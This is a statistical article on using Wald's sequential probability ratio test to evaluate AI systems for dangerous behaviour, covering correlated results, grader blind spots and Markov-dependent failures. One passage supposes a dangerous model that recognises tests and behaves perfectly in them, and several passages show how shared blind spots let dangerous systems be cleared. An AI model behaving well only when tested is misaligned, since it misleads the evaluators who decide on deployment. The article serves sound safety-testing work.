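# Dependent, nonstationary and strategically generated evidence in sequential AI testing

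## Wald's sequential test and what it assumes

In sequential testing, the tester looks at results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The best-known method is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which goes back to Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). People who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour have good reason to want such a method, since every test run uses computing time and often a person's attention. However, the standard theory of the SPRT assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution, and results from AI tests often fit that assumption badly. When they do, only part of the theory still holds.

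QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces the method to wartime ordnance work. The US Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. Statisticians would fix the number of firings in advance, say 1,000, and call a design superior if it won more than 53% of them. Captain Garret L. Schuyler objected that this was wasteful, because an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds how the trial would end. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, then at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, worked on the problem without fully solving it and took it to Wald.

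Wald devised a stopping rule that keeps the total chance of error under control when testers check the data repeatedly. Repeatedly checking a fixed-size test and stopping at the first convincing result doesn't control that chance, because every extra look at the data is another chance of a misleading result.

### Two hypotheses and two errors

Suppose an evaluator sends an AI system a series of requests it should refuse, and marks each response as a pass or a failure. The two hypotheses are that the failure rate is 1%, which would be acceptable, and that it is 5%, which would be dangerous. The evaluator could judge an acceptable system dangerous (a false alarm) or a dangerous system acceptable (a false clearance), and sets a target probability of 5% for each error. Statisticians write α for the false-alarm target and β for the false-clearance target.

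Assume for now that the results are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every test has the same chance of failure, whether that is 1% or 5%. "Independent" means that earlier results don't change that chance, so after three failures in a row, the next test is as likely to fail as the first was.

Wald's test measures evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed data if the system is dangerous divided by their probability if it is acceptable. A single failure has a ratio of 0.05/0.01 = 5, and a single pass has a ratio of 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the trials are independent, the ratios multiply, so one failure and ten passes give 5 × 0.96¹⁰, or about 3.3, which is mild evidence of danger.

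Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. On the natural-log scale, a failure adds 1.609 to the running total and a pass subtracts 0.0412, so it takes about 39 passes to offset one failure.

### The test step by step

Wald's rule has two thresholds for the likelihood ratio. The upper one is (1 − β)/α, here 0.95/0.05 = 19. The lower one is β/(1 − α), here 1/19. In logarithms they are plus and minus 2.944. The procedure is then:

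1. Start the total at zero.
2. Run one test. Add 1.609 for a failure or subtract 0.0412 for a pass.
3. If the total has reached +2.944 or more, stop and judge the system dangerous. If it has reached −2.944 or less, stop and clear the system. Otherwise go back to step 2.

An unbroken run of 72 passes brings the total to −2.969 and clears the system (71 passes leave it just short, at −2.928). Two failures add up to 3.219, so they condemn the system if at most six passes have come before the second failure. With seven passes the total falls below the threshold and testing goes on. Every further failure moves both boundaries by about 39 passes:

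| Failures so far | Total passes that clear the system | Latest failure condemns if total passes are at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 72 | – |
| 1 | 111 | never |
| 2 | 150 | 6 |
| 3 | 189 | 45 |
| 4 | 228 | 84 |

An acceptable system has a 48% chance of passing all of its first 72 tests (0.99⁷²), so nearly half of acceptable systems are cleared at the earliest possible point. A dangerous system has a 2.5% chance of being cleared this way (0.95⁷²), which is half of the 5% false-clearance rate that the target allows.

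The two hypotheses leave out every failure rate between 1% and 5%. At a true rate of about 2.5%, failures and passes cancel on average, and the total fluctuates until it crosses one threshold or the other by chance. An evaluator who chooses 1% and 5% is in effect accepting either verdict for a system whose failure rate falls between them.

### Why the error rates stay bounded

Wald's control of the two errors relies on the likelihood ratio being a martingale whenever the hypothesis in its denominator is true, which does not require the observations to be independent. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

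In the running example, if the system is acceptable, the next test multiplies the likelihood ratio by 5 with probability 0.01 and by 0.95/0.99 with probability 0.99. The average multiplier is 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.

The general case works the same way. Write f₀(x | past) and f₁(x | past) for the chance of the next result x, given all earlier results, under the acceptable and the dangerous hypothesis. The next result multiplies the likelihood ratio by f₁/f₀. To average that multiplier under the acceptable hypothesis, weight it by f₀ and sum over the possible results:

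Σ f₀(x | past) × f₁(x | past) / f₀(x | past) = Σ f₁(x | past) = 1

This assumes that any result possible under one hypothesis is possible under the other. The line still holds if f₀ depends on earlier results or changes from test to test.

The ratio starts at 1, so if the system is acceptable, the ratio's expected value when the test stops is at most 1. Every run that ends in a false alarm ends with a ratio of at least 19. If *a* is the probability of a false alarm, those runs contribute at least 19*a* to the expected value, so 19*a* ≤ 1 and *a* is at most 1/19, or 5.26%. The same argument, with the ratio inverted and the system assumed to be dangerous, gives the same limit for the probability *b* of a false clearance.

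*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a slightly sharper version. Any sequence of results that ends at the upper threshold is at least 19 times as probable under the dangerous hypothesis as under the acceptable one. Summing the probabilities of all such sequences gives 19*a* ≤ 1 − *b*. The same argument at the lower threshold gives 19*b* ≤ 1 − *a*. Adding the two inequalities, *a* + *b* can't exceed 10%.

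So the evaluator who asked for error rates of 5% and 5% is guaranteed a sum of at most 10%, but each error rate separately is only guaranteed to be at most 5.26%. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, object that common software packages nevertheless use these approximate thresholds. Thresholds of 20 and 1/20 do guarantee at most 5% each. In the running example, they require only slightly more evidence. Clearance takes 73 straight passes, and two failures condemn the system only if at most five passes have come before the second.

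The actual error rates usually lie below the bounds because of overshoot: the ratio seldom lands exactly on a threshold and usually jumps past it. Two failures at the start, for example, take the ratio to 25, well past 19. Adding up the probabilities of all possible paths in the running example, with i.i.d. results and thresholds of 19 and 1/19, gives a false-alarm rate of about 2.9% and a false-clearance rate of almost exactly 5%. The rates differ because a failure changes the ratio by a much larger factor than a pass does, so there is little overshoot at the lower threshold. Overshoot can be much larger than this. In a simulation of 20,000 tests with targets of 5% and 10%, QuantEcon found error rates of 1.2% and 2.2%. Each observation there was so informative that the average test ended after 1.59 observations.

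Ville's inequality gives a stronger guarantee about false alarms. If the system is acceptable, the probability that the likelihood ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the evaluator tests and whatever her reason for stopping. Statisticians later extended this idea to e-processes, a wider class of running measures of evidence.

In theory, the bound extends well beyond i.i.d. data. In *Change, dependence, and discovery*, a review of the statistician Tze Leung Lai's work, Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025) write the SPRT for observations that may depend on one another and may change in distribution. Each new term in the sum is the log of f₁(x | past)/f₀(x | past), and the thresholds work as before. *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023) includes the matching result that the likelihood ratio is a martingale for joint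 distributions in general. Markov chains, in which the next result depends on the past only through the present one, are a special case.

The bound does require the correct joint likelihood. An evaluator who multiplies by 5 for each failure and by 0.96 for each pass is assuming that the results are independent. Suppose that for an acceptable system the chance of failure jumps to 20% immediately after a failure. The average multiplier at that point is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.96, or about 1.77. The running product is then neither the likelihood ratio of the process that generated the results nor a martingale, so the proof above doesn't apply to it. To correct this, the evaluator would have to know both the 20% figure, to include it in f₀, and the corresponding figure for a dangerous system, to include it in f₁.

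### What independence adds

The error bound doesn't determine how long the test will take, or even guarantee that it will end. Wald's theory relies on the i.i.d. assumption for both, and for the claim that the SPRT is the best available test. *Private Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Statisticians* (Zhang, Mei and Cummings, 2022) likewise gives Wald's approximate error rates for general joint distributions, and adds the i.i.d. assumption for expected sample size.

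With i.i.d. observations and two different hypotheses, the chance that the test is still running after *n* observations shrinks at least geometrically, so the expected length is finite. Wald's identity then gives its value. Let T be the number of tests run and Z the amount that one test adds to the log-likelihood ratio. The identity is

expected final total = expected T × expected Z

The proof shows where the assumptions are needed. The final total is the sum of every possible test's contribution, which is zero if the evaluator never reaches that test. Whether she reaches test 50 depends only on the first 49 results. Because the tests are independent, the result of test 50 doesn't depend on those results, so its expected contribution is the expected value of Z times the probability of reaching it. Because the tests are identically distributed, that expected value is the same for all of them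 and factors out of the sum. The other factor is the sum of the probabilities of reaching each test, which equals the expected number of tests.

For an acceptable system, one test changes the total by an average of 0.01 × 1.609 − 0.99 × 0.0412 = −0.0247. If the evaluator ignores overshoot and takes both error rates as 5%, the expected final total is 0.05 × 2.944 − 0.95 × 2.944 = −2.65. Dividing this by the average change per test gives an expected length of about 107 tests. For a dangerous system, the average change per test is +0.0413, the expected final total is +2.65, and the expected length is about 64 tests. Overshoot raises the true averages to about 113 tests for an acceptable system and just under 80 for a dangerous one.

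A test of fixed size needs 181 runs to bring both error rates under 5% (the evaluator judges the system dangerous if five or more fail). On average, the sequential test therefore needs over a third fewer runs if the system is acceptable and over half fewer if it is dangerous. A single sequential test can still take more than 181 runs.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved the third result in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. Any other test, sequential or fixed, whose two error rates are no higher than those of a given SPRT needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. A tester therefore cannot improve on the SPRT's average length for dangerous systems by accepting a longer test for acceptable ones, at least not without raising an error rate.

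The theorem doesn't carry over to dependent data. Fuh (2003), in *SPRT and CUSUM in Hidden Markov Models*, notes that Wald and Wolfowitz's argument breaks down when observations are not i.i.d., and that for Markov chains it had remained open whether the SPRT was optimal in any sense. Lai proved a general substitute in 1981. As Tartakovsky and colleagues present it, the SPRT is still asymptotically optimal for dependent and changing observations. This means that as both permitted error rates shrink towards zero, the ratio of the test's expected length to the shortest possible expected length tends to 1.

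Lai's theorem requires the log-likelihood ratio per observation to converge fast enough to a fixed value under each hypothesis, positive under one and negative under the other. If convergence is too slow, even a test with the correct likelihood can have an infinite expected length. Because the theorem describes a limit, it doesn't establish how close to optimal a test with 5% error rates will be.

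If the data are dependent and the evaluator uses the right joint likelihood, the error bound therefore still holds, but Wald's simple formula for the length of the test no longer applies, and the test is only approximately optimal, under extra conditions. If she uses the wrong joint likelihood, the error bound is no longer guaranteed either.

### Four ways in which AI testing departs from the model

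Test results can be correlated, meaning that one result carries information about the next. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sampled prompts up to 100 times each. A hundred answers to one prompt are all affected by whatever makes that prompt easy or hard, so they provide less information about the failure rate across all prompts than answers to a hundred different prompts would.

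**Adaptive choice of tests.** Evaluators often use earlier results to decide what to test next and how much to test it. For example, the software in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) delays stopping when a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, so that rare successes have more time to appear. Earlier results therefore affect how many attempts each part of the evaluation contributes.

The failure rate can change during the test. If a developer swaps in a newer checkpoint (a version of the model saved later in training) after 40 straight passes, the test will clear the new version after another 32 passes, even though more than half of the evidence comes from the old one.

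The tested model, or the company that built it, may have a stake in the verdict and strategically shape the results. Wald's calculation gives a dangerous model, one that fails on 5% of requests, a 2.5% chance of passing 72 tests in a row. If that model recognises every test and behaves perfectly in it, it is certain to pass all 72, even though it still fails on 5% of real requests.

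## Correlated test results and shared causes

Test results are independent if the probability of any sequence of outcomes equals the product of the separate probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ)

Wald's standard theory assumes that test results are independent under each hypothesis, so that the probability of a sequence of results is the product of their individual probabilities. Zero correlation between every pair of results is a slightly weaker condition, because three results can be jointly dependent even if any two of them are independent. But correlation is much easier to measure, and a nonzero correlation is enough to show that the product rule fails.

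Whether results are independent also depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. If the model generates each answer with fresh random numbers, repeated answers to one prompt are independent evidence about the failure rate on that prompt, but not about the rate across all prompts.

Questions built from one template or passage have a similar problem. A model that misreads the passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Collecting more prompts and passages helps with both repeated answers and related questions.

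Adding prompts doesn't correct for a fault in the harness (the software that runs the tests) or the grader (the person or model that marks the answers). If the harness cuts off long answers, or the grader doesn't recognise a certain kind of harmful answer, the fault affects prompts that have nothing else in common.

Checkpoints of one training run are correlated because they share the same initial random weights and most of their training data. Three clean checkpoints are therefore much weaker evidence than three clean models trained separately. This holds even if the true failure rate is the same at every checkpoint; a changing rate is a separate problem.

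### What repeated prompts do to the error rates

Take the extreme case in which a prompt either always makes the system fail or never does. A dangerous system fails on 5% of prompts and an acceptable one on 1%. The evaluator draws prompts at random, sends each one several times in a row, and scores every answer as if it were a new observation. With four or more answers per prompt, the first bad prompt always condemns the system, and a clearance requires 72 passes without one. The error rates follow directly:

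| Answers per prompt | Prompts behind the earliest clearance | False alarms | False clearances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72 | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 18 | 16.5% | 39.7% |
| 12 | 6 | 5.9% | 73.5% |
| 72 | 1 | 1.0% | 95.0% |

False alarms become rarer again in the lower rows only because the evaluator sees so few prompts that she seldom gets a bad one. Real prompts are usually less extreme, and many produce a failure only some of the time, so the errors are smaller but have the same cause.

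### Effective sample size

The effective sample size expresses the loss of information as a number of independent tests. Suppose that each of *n* results has variance σ², and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains *n* terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

An average of *m* independent results would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

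m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For positive ρ, *m* approaches 1/ρ as *n* grows and never exceeds it. If ρ is 0.05, then 1,000 tests count as 1,000/50.95, or about 20, independent tests. The first 100 count as about 17, so the other 900 add fewer than three.

This ceiling applies when every result is correlated with every other. If results are correlated only within groups, such as answers to the same prompt, the formula gives the effective size of each group, and the evaluator can add more groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example in which prompts vary uniformly in difficulty, from those the model never gets right to those it always does. Sampling two answers per prompt instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, sampling four reduces it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Here ρ is 1/3, so any number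 of answers to one prompt is equivalent to at most three answers to different prompts.

An evaluator can't simply put the effective sample size into Wald's test, because it measures the precision of an average, not the strength of a likelihood ratio. Suppose a condition shared by a whole test session shifts the failure rate, so that the rate follows a beta distribution (a standard family of distributions between 0 and 1). The mean rate is 5% for a dangerous system and 1% for an acceptable one, and any two results in a session have a correlation of 0.05. The chance of passing 72 tests in a row in one session is then 22% for a dangerous system and 74% for an acceptable one, compared with 2.5% and 48% if the results were independent.

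Those 72 passes are therefore only 3.4 times as probable for an acceptable system as for a dangerous one. The ordinary calculation gives 19.5. Treating the 72 tests as 16 independent ones, as the formula suggests, gives 1.9, which is too low. With the correct likelihood, clearing a system takes about 850 consecutive passes.

### The cap from a shared blind spot

With that beta distribution, enough passes will eventually clear the system. A shared blind spot can make clearance impossible.

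Suppose that, with probability *c*, the whole battery of tests makes a dangerous system look exactly like an acceptable one. The grader might be unable to recognise the one kind of harm that the system causes, for example. Then

P(data | dangerous) = c × P(data | acceptable) + (1 − c) × P(data | dangerous, no blind spot)

The last term can't be negative, so P(data | dangerous) is at least c × P(data | acceptable). The likelihood ratio in favour of safety, P(data | acceptable)/P(data | dangerous), is therefore at most 1/c, however many tests the evaluator runs and whatever the results.

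If *c* is 0.1, the ratio can't exceed 10. Clearance requires 19, so the system can never be cleared. The ratio is 6.8 after 72 straight passes and 9.98 after 200. Clearance is possible only if *c* is below 1/19, or about 5.3%. It takes 83 straight passes when *c* is 2% and 143 when *c* is 5%.

An evaluator who doesn't know about the blind spot will keep clearing systems after 72 passes. In the 10% of cases where the blind spot is present, a dangerous system has the same 97% chance of clearance as an acceptable one. Overall, the false-clearance rate rises from 5% to about 14%.

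The correlation between results barely reveals this. When *c* is 0.1, two results from a dangerous system have a correlation of only about 0.003, which caps the effective sample size at about 300. The evaluator can't estimate even that small correlation from one battery, because the blind spot affects either all of her results or none of them. She has to learn about *c* another way, for instance by running the same battery on systems she already knows are dangerous.

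A second battery with a different harness and grader raises the cap by an amount that depends on how many causes of error it shares with the first. If each battery has a 10% chance of a blind spot and the two are independent, both have one with probability 1%, and the cap is 100. But if the second battery has a blind spot half the time when the first does, both have one with probability 5%, and the cap is 20.

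### How much correlation researchers have measured

For related questions, Miller adapted clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, to AI evaluations. The standard error measures how far an average score would typically vary if one drew a new set of questions. The usual formula assumes independent questions. The clustered version adds a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

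clustered SE² = usual SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from one cluster, s̄ is the average over the whole evaluation, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If the model tends to get both questions right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the extra terms tend to cancel.

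Miller applied both formulas to Anthropic models on three evaluations. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains each of its mathematics problems in ten languages. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio between the two standard errors gives an effective sample size:

| Evaluation | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ usual SE | Effective sample size |
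| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but nearly three times the effective sample size. The correlation within MGSM clusters is about 0.28, which is easy to calculate because the clusters are all the same size. The evaluator couldn't have guessed these figures from the number of questions, or even the number of clusters.

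More recent work has mostly made the method easier to use. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that computes clustered standard errors from the output of common evaluation software, and its documentation paper claims no new statistical method. The paper attributes Miller's threefold figure to sampling the same item repeatedly, but in Miller's data the figure comes from DROP, where different questions share a passage.

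In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much benchmark scores vary between checkpoints near the end of training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of models with one billion parameters, accuracy on the science benchmark ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. A standard error calculated from a single checkpoint's answers does not include this variation. Heineman and colleagues also found that some benchmarks, such as BoolQ, have little sampling error but vary a lot between checkpoints.

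They also trained ten models that differed only in their initial random weights and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also tended to vary more between these models. This checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the variation between benchmarks in the effect of the initial weights, and for 86% in the effect of data order. It is therefore a useful guide to how sensitive a benchmark is to random differences in training, and it takes little compute to measure.

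Averaging checkpoints does not remove those accidents, because all the checkpoints of one run share them. Heineman and colleagues report modest gains from averaging. They used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model, judged by its average score on 30 benchmarks. Averaging the scores of the final checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3%.

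An evaluator who wants a second grader with different blind spots needs to know how often different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

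Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture. An evaluator who chooses a rival company's best model as a second grader may therefore gain less independence than she hoped.

This measure has two limits. Two models whose training has nothing in common can still choose the same wrong option because it is plausible. The figures also leave out how often both models are wrong, which an evaluator would need to estimate the chance that both graders miss an error. Kim and colleagues did show, however, that shared errors distort grading. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and marked other models' answers correct when they matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate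 than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that both had given. They underrated models more accurate than themselves.

Graders on a panel also make correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 voters were independent and each right only 70% of the time, their majority would be right on 95% of questions.

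*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and all 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. A few of these failures could be due to errors in the answer key. Answering exam questions is also very different from judging whether an answer is harmful, so these figures can't provide a value for *c*. But they make it hard to justify multiplying the error rates of several model graders as if the graders were independent.

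### Scoring whole blocks

The simplest remedy is to treat each group of related results as one observation. Wang (2026), in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, describes a sequential test that does this for a benchmark of how well vision models read price charts. Results for the same asset and dates form an episode and depend on one another. Wang points out that shuffling the results doesn't remove this dependence. The test remains valid if the evaluator averages the scores in each episode and updates the evidence once per episode, provided that the episodes are independent.

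The same idea works in the running example. Let F be the share of answers to one prompt that fail. After each prompt, multiply the evidence for safety by

1 + 0.842 × (0.05 − F)

A prompt with no failures multiplies the evidence by 0.99/0.95, and a prompt with only failures divides it by 5. Wald's test uses the same factors for a single pass and a single failure. If the system's true failure rate is 5% or more, F averages at least 0.05 and the average multiplier is at most 1, however strongly the answers to one prompt are correlated. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the evidence for safety ever reaches 19 for such a system is at most 1/19, or 5.26%.

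Clearance now takes at least 72 prompts instead of 72 answers. With four answers per prompt, the evaluator needs at least 288 answers, but the false-clearance rate, which was 39.7% in the extreme case, is now at most 5.26%. If she can write new prompts easily and only wants to know the average failure rate, she should use one answer per prompt and stop at 72.

Block scoring requires the evaluator to know which prompts belong in the same block. Two prompts from the same template belong in one block, and separating them brings back the original error. If the same grader scores every prompt and may have a blind spot, then strictly speaking the whole battery is one block.

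### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model describes the correlation inside each block to extract more information from it. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of this kind, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. Its models follow the nested structure of an evaluation, in which answers belong to prompts, prompts to tasks, and tasks to broader areas of capability. Each prompt has its own failure rate, which the model treats as a draw from a distribution for the whole task. Answers to a prompt are independent given that prompt's failure rate. Because the rates are unknown, the model estimates them all together and pulls the estimate for a prompt with few answers towards the average for its task. This is called partial pooling.

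To use such a model in Wald's test, the evaluator calculates the probability of each prompt's results under each hypothesis, averaging over that prompt's possible failure rates. She then takes the ratio of the two probabilities and multiplies the ratios across prompts. Suppose that the prompts' failure rates follow beta distributions and that two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. Six clean answers to one prompt then count about as much as 2.4 independent passes. The evaluator can clear the system after 30 clean prompts, or 180 answers, while block scoring would need 72 prompts, or 432 answers.

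That saving depends on the assumed correlation. If each prompt in fact always fails or never fails, a dangerous system has a 21% chance of getting through 30 prompts without a failure, not the 2.4% the evaluator would have believed.

This approach also assumes that the model has the right shape and that results within a group are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. *Knowing When to Stop*, whose stopping software uses the same approach, reports a simulation in which intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. It also warns that pulling estimates towards the group average can make intervals too narrow when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%.

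Tests for rare failures fall in that region. The software's default prior (the distribution it assumes before seeing any data) is centred on a success rate of 50%, and a failure rate of 1% lies about three standard deviations from that centre. Users can change the default, and they ought to for the running example. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* also leaves such choices to the analyst. According to its documentation, it is for people who have already explored their data and understood the candidate models.

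Hierarchical models may do better than simpler methods when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared them with the cluster bootstrap, which recalculates a score many times from randomly chosen clusters. On question-and-answer benchmarks, the hierarchical models gave less biased estimates. On a benchmark of AI agents, their estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount and type of data available. This stability doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because partial pooling makes estimates more stable even when the group average is a poor guide to the individual prompt.

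A hierarchical model can estimate how much prompts differ because the data contain many prompts. With only one grader, the data contain no information about how much graders differ, even if the model includes a level for graders. The estimate of that variation comes entirely from the prior, so the evaluator still has to choose *c* by judgement.

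## Sequential tests for Markov-dependent results

When a group of results shares a prompt or grader, every result in the group is correlated with every other. Correlation can also come from the order of the tests. If the evaluator runs them in one long conversation, a refusal that stays in the context may make the next refusal more likely. The correlation is then strongest between neighbouring results and fades to almost nothing between results far apart.

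The simplest model of this is a Markov chain with two states, pass and failure. Let *p* be the long-run failure rate and ρ the lag-one correlation, which is the correlation between one result and the next. Then:

- after a pass, the chance of failure is p(1 − ρ)
- after a failure, it is p + ρ(1 − p)

The first test fails with probability *p*. If ρ is 0, the chance of failure is also *p* after either a pass or a failure, and the results are independent. If ρ is 0.5, a dangerous system with a failure rate of 5% fails after 2.5% of its passes and 52.5% of its failures. An acceptable system with a rate of 1% fails after 0.5% of its passes and 50.5% of its failures. Both systems therefore fail in bursts, and they differ almost entirely in how often a burst begins.

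Two results *k* tests apart have a correlation of ρᵏ, so the dependence weakens as the gap between them grows. More tests therefore keep adding information, whereas under a shared cause the effective sample size has an upper limit, however many tests are run.

### Running the independent test on a chain

Suppose the evaluator runs the test from the running example, with thresholds of 19 and 1/19, and treats the results as independent. The average change in her total depends only on the failure rate, so for every ρ it is +0.0413 per test for a dangerous system and −0.0247 for an acceptable one. In the long run, the total still drifts towards the correct threshold.

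It fluctuates more on the way, however. Over a long run, the correlations between each result and its neighbours on both sides multiply the variance of the total by

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

This factor is 1.5 when ρ is 0.2, 3 when it is 0.5 and 9 when it is 0.8. Larger fluctuations carry the total across the wrong threshold more often. The chance that a dangerous system passes its first 72 tests, and so gets the earliest possible clearance, is 0.95 × (1 − 0.05(1 − ρ))⁷¹. Adding up the probabilities of all possible paths gives the full error rates:

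| ρ | Dangerous system passes first 72 tests | All false clearances | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 5.2% | 10.5% | 7.3% |
| 0.5 | 15.7% | 26.4% | 11.4% |
| 0.8 | 46.5% | 55.2% | 9.5% |

A correlation of 0.2, which few evaluators would notice, doubles the rate at which the test clears dangerous systems. At 0.8, the test clears more than half of them.

The false alarms come from bursts of failures. Three failures in a row are enough to reject a system if at most 45 passes came before them. When ρ is 0.5, an acceptable system that has just failed has a 26% chance of failing the next two tests as well, compared with 0.01% if results were independent. When ρ is 0.8, the bursts are longer but rarer, and the false alarm rate falls slightly.

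### Scoring with the correct likelihood

The evaluator who knows ρ can correct the scores. Each result now multiplies the likelihood ratio by the chance of that result given the previous one if the system is dangerous, divided by the same chance if it is acceptable. With ρ at 0.5 the multipliers are:

| Previous result | Next result | Independent test | Markov test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | Pass | 0.960 | 0.980 |
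| Pass | Failure | 5 | 5 |
| Failure | Failure | 5 | 1.04 |
| Failure | Pass | 0.960 | 0.960 |

The first failure in a burst counts in full, and the later ones add almost no evidence. Three failures in a row multiply the likelihood ratio by about 5.4, instead of the 125 they would if the results were independent. Passes also count for less, because a dangerous system often goes a long time between bursts of failures.

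Clearance therefore takes longer. After *n* straight passes the likelihood ratio is

(0.95/0.99) × [(1 − 0.05(1 − ρ))/(1 − 0.01(1 − ρ))]ⁿ⁻¹

The likelihood ratio first falls to 1/19 after 72 passes if ρ is 0, after 90 if ρ is 0.2, after 144 if ρ is 0.5 and after 362 if ρ is 0.8. The number of passes needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), because the typical gap between bursts does. An evaluator who multiplied 72 by the variance factor would wait for 216 passes if ρ is 0.5 and 648 if ρ is 0.8, far more than she needs. That factor gives the effective sample size for an average, which, as with a shared cause, is the wrong correction for a likelihood ratio.

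Wald's error bounds apply again because the product is the true likelihood ratio of the two hypotheses, but they cover only those two hypotheses. With ρ at 0.5, the test does not reject a system that fails every time from the start until the 36th failure. Such a run is very unlikely under either hypothesis, and an evaluator who sees ten failures in a row should stop trusting the Markov chain model.

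### Error rates and test length for a chain

The theory for such tests goes back to the 1960s. Phatarfod, in *Sequential Tests for Normal Markov Sequence*, keeps Wald's two thresholds but needs a new version of his fundamental identity, the equation that yields both the error rates and the length of the test. For independent scores Z, with a total of S when the test stops after T observations, the identity is

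E[exp(θS) / M(θ)ᵀ] = 1, where M(θ) = E[exp(θZ)]

Phatarfod replaces M(θ) with λ(θ), the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. In the two-state case, each entry is a transition probability multiplied by exp(θ × that transition's score). His version also has correction factors that depend on the first and last states. *Generalizations of Wald's fundamental identity of sequential analysis to Markov chains* gives another extension to finite-state chains.

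To estimate an error rate, one looks for the nonzero value θ₀ at which λ(θ₀) = 1, so that the power of λ drops out. With thresholds at plus and minus *h*, and ignoring overshoot and the correction factors, the chance of reaching the lower threshold first is

1 / (1 + exp(−hθ₀))

For a dangerous system and the correct likelihood, θ₀ is −1. With *h* at 2.944 the formula gives a false-clearance rate of 5%.

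The identity holds even when the scores come from the wrong model, so it also covers an evaluator who wrongly assumes independence. If ρ is 0.5, θ₀ shrinks to about −0.40 and the formula gives 23%, against an exact figure of 26%. The formula is much less accurate for false alarms, giving 32% when the exact rate is 11%. A burst of failures tends to carry the total well past the upper threshold, and the formula ignores that overshoot. Phatarfod warns that the expressions are only approximate for this reason. With hypotheses as lopsided as 1% and 5%, adding up the paths by computer is safer.

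The size of θ₀ also determines how far the thresholds would have to move if the evaluator kept the wrong scores. To bring false clearances back to about 5%, the evaluator would have to raise *h* from 2.944 to about 7.3, and clearance would take nearly 180 straight passes, compared with 144 with the right scores. Moving the thresholds works only because the total drifts in the right direction.

In *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2021) prove a related condition for tests with a fixed sample size that use the wrong distributions. If the average score under the true distribution lies on the wrong side of the threshold, the error rate no longer shrinks exponentially as the sample size grows. They also analyse Wald's test with wrong distributions but assume independent observations throughout, so their results don't give the error rates in the table above.

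For the length of the test, Phatarfod, in *A Note on Cumulative Sums of Markovian Variables*, derives a Markov version of Wald's formula:

expected final total = expected T × average score + correction

The correction depends only on the test's starting and ending states, so it doesn't grow with the length of the test. In the running example with ρ = 0.5 and a dangerous system, it changes the expected length by at most about two tests. Most of the extra length comes from the lower average score.

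Some dependent data need no new theory. One example is numerical grades that follow a normal autoregression, in which each grade's deviation from the mean is ρ times the previous deviation, plus fresh noise. If the evaluator knows ρ and the noise variance, she can subtract ρ times the previous grade from each new one. Phatarfod shows that a test of the mean then has independent scores, so all of Wald's theory applies. Subtraction doesn't make the scores independent when the results are passes and failures, because the previous result changes the whole distribution of the next score.

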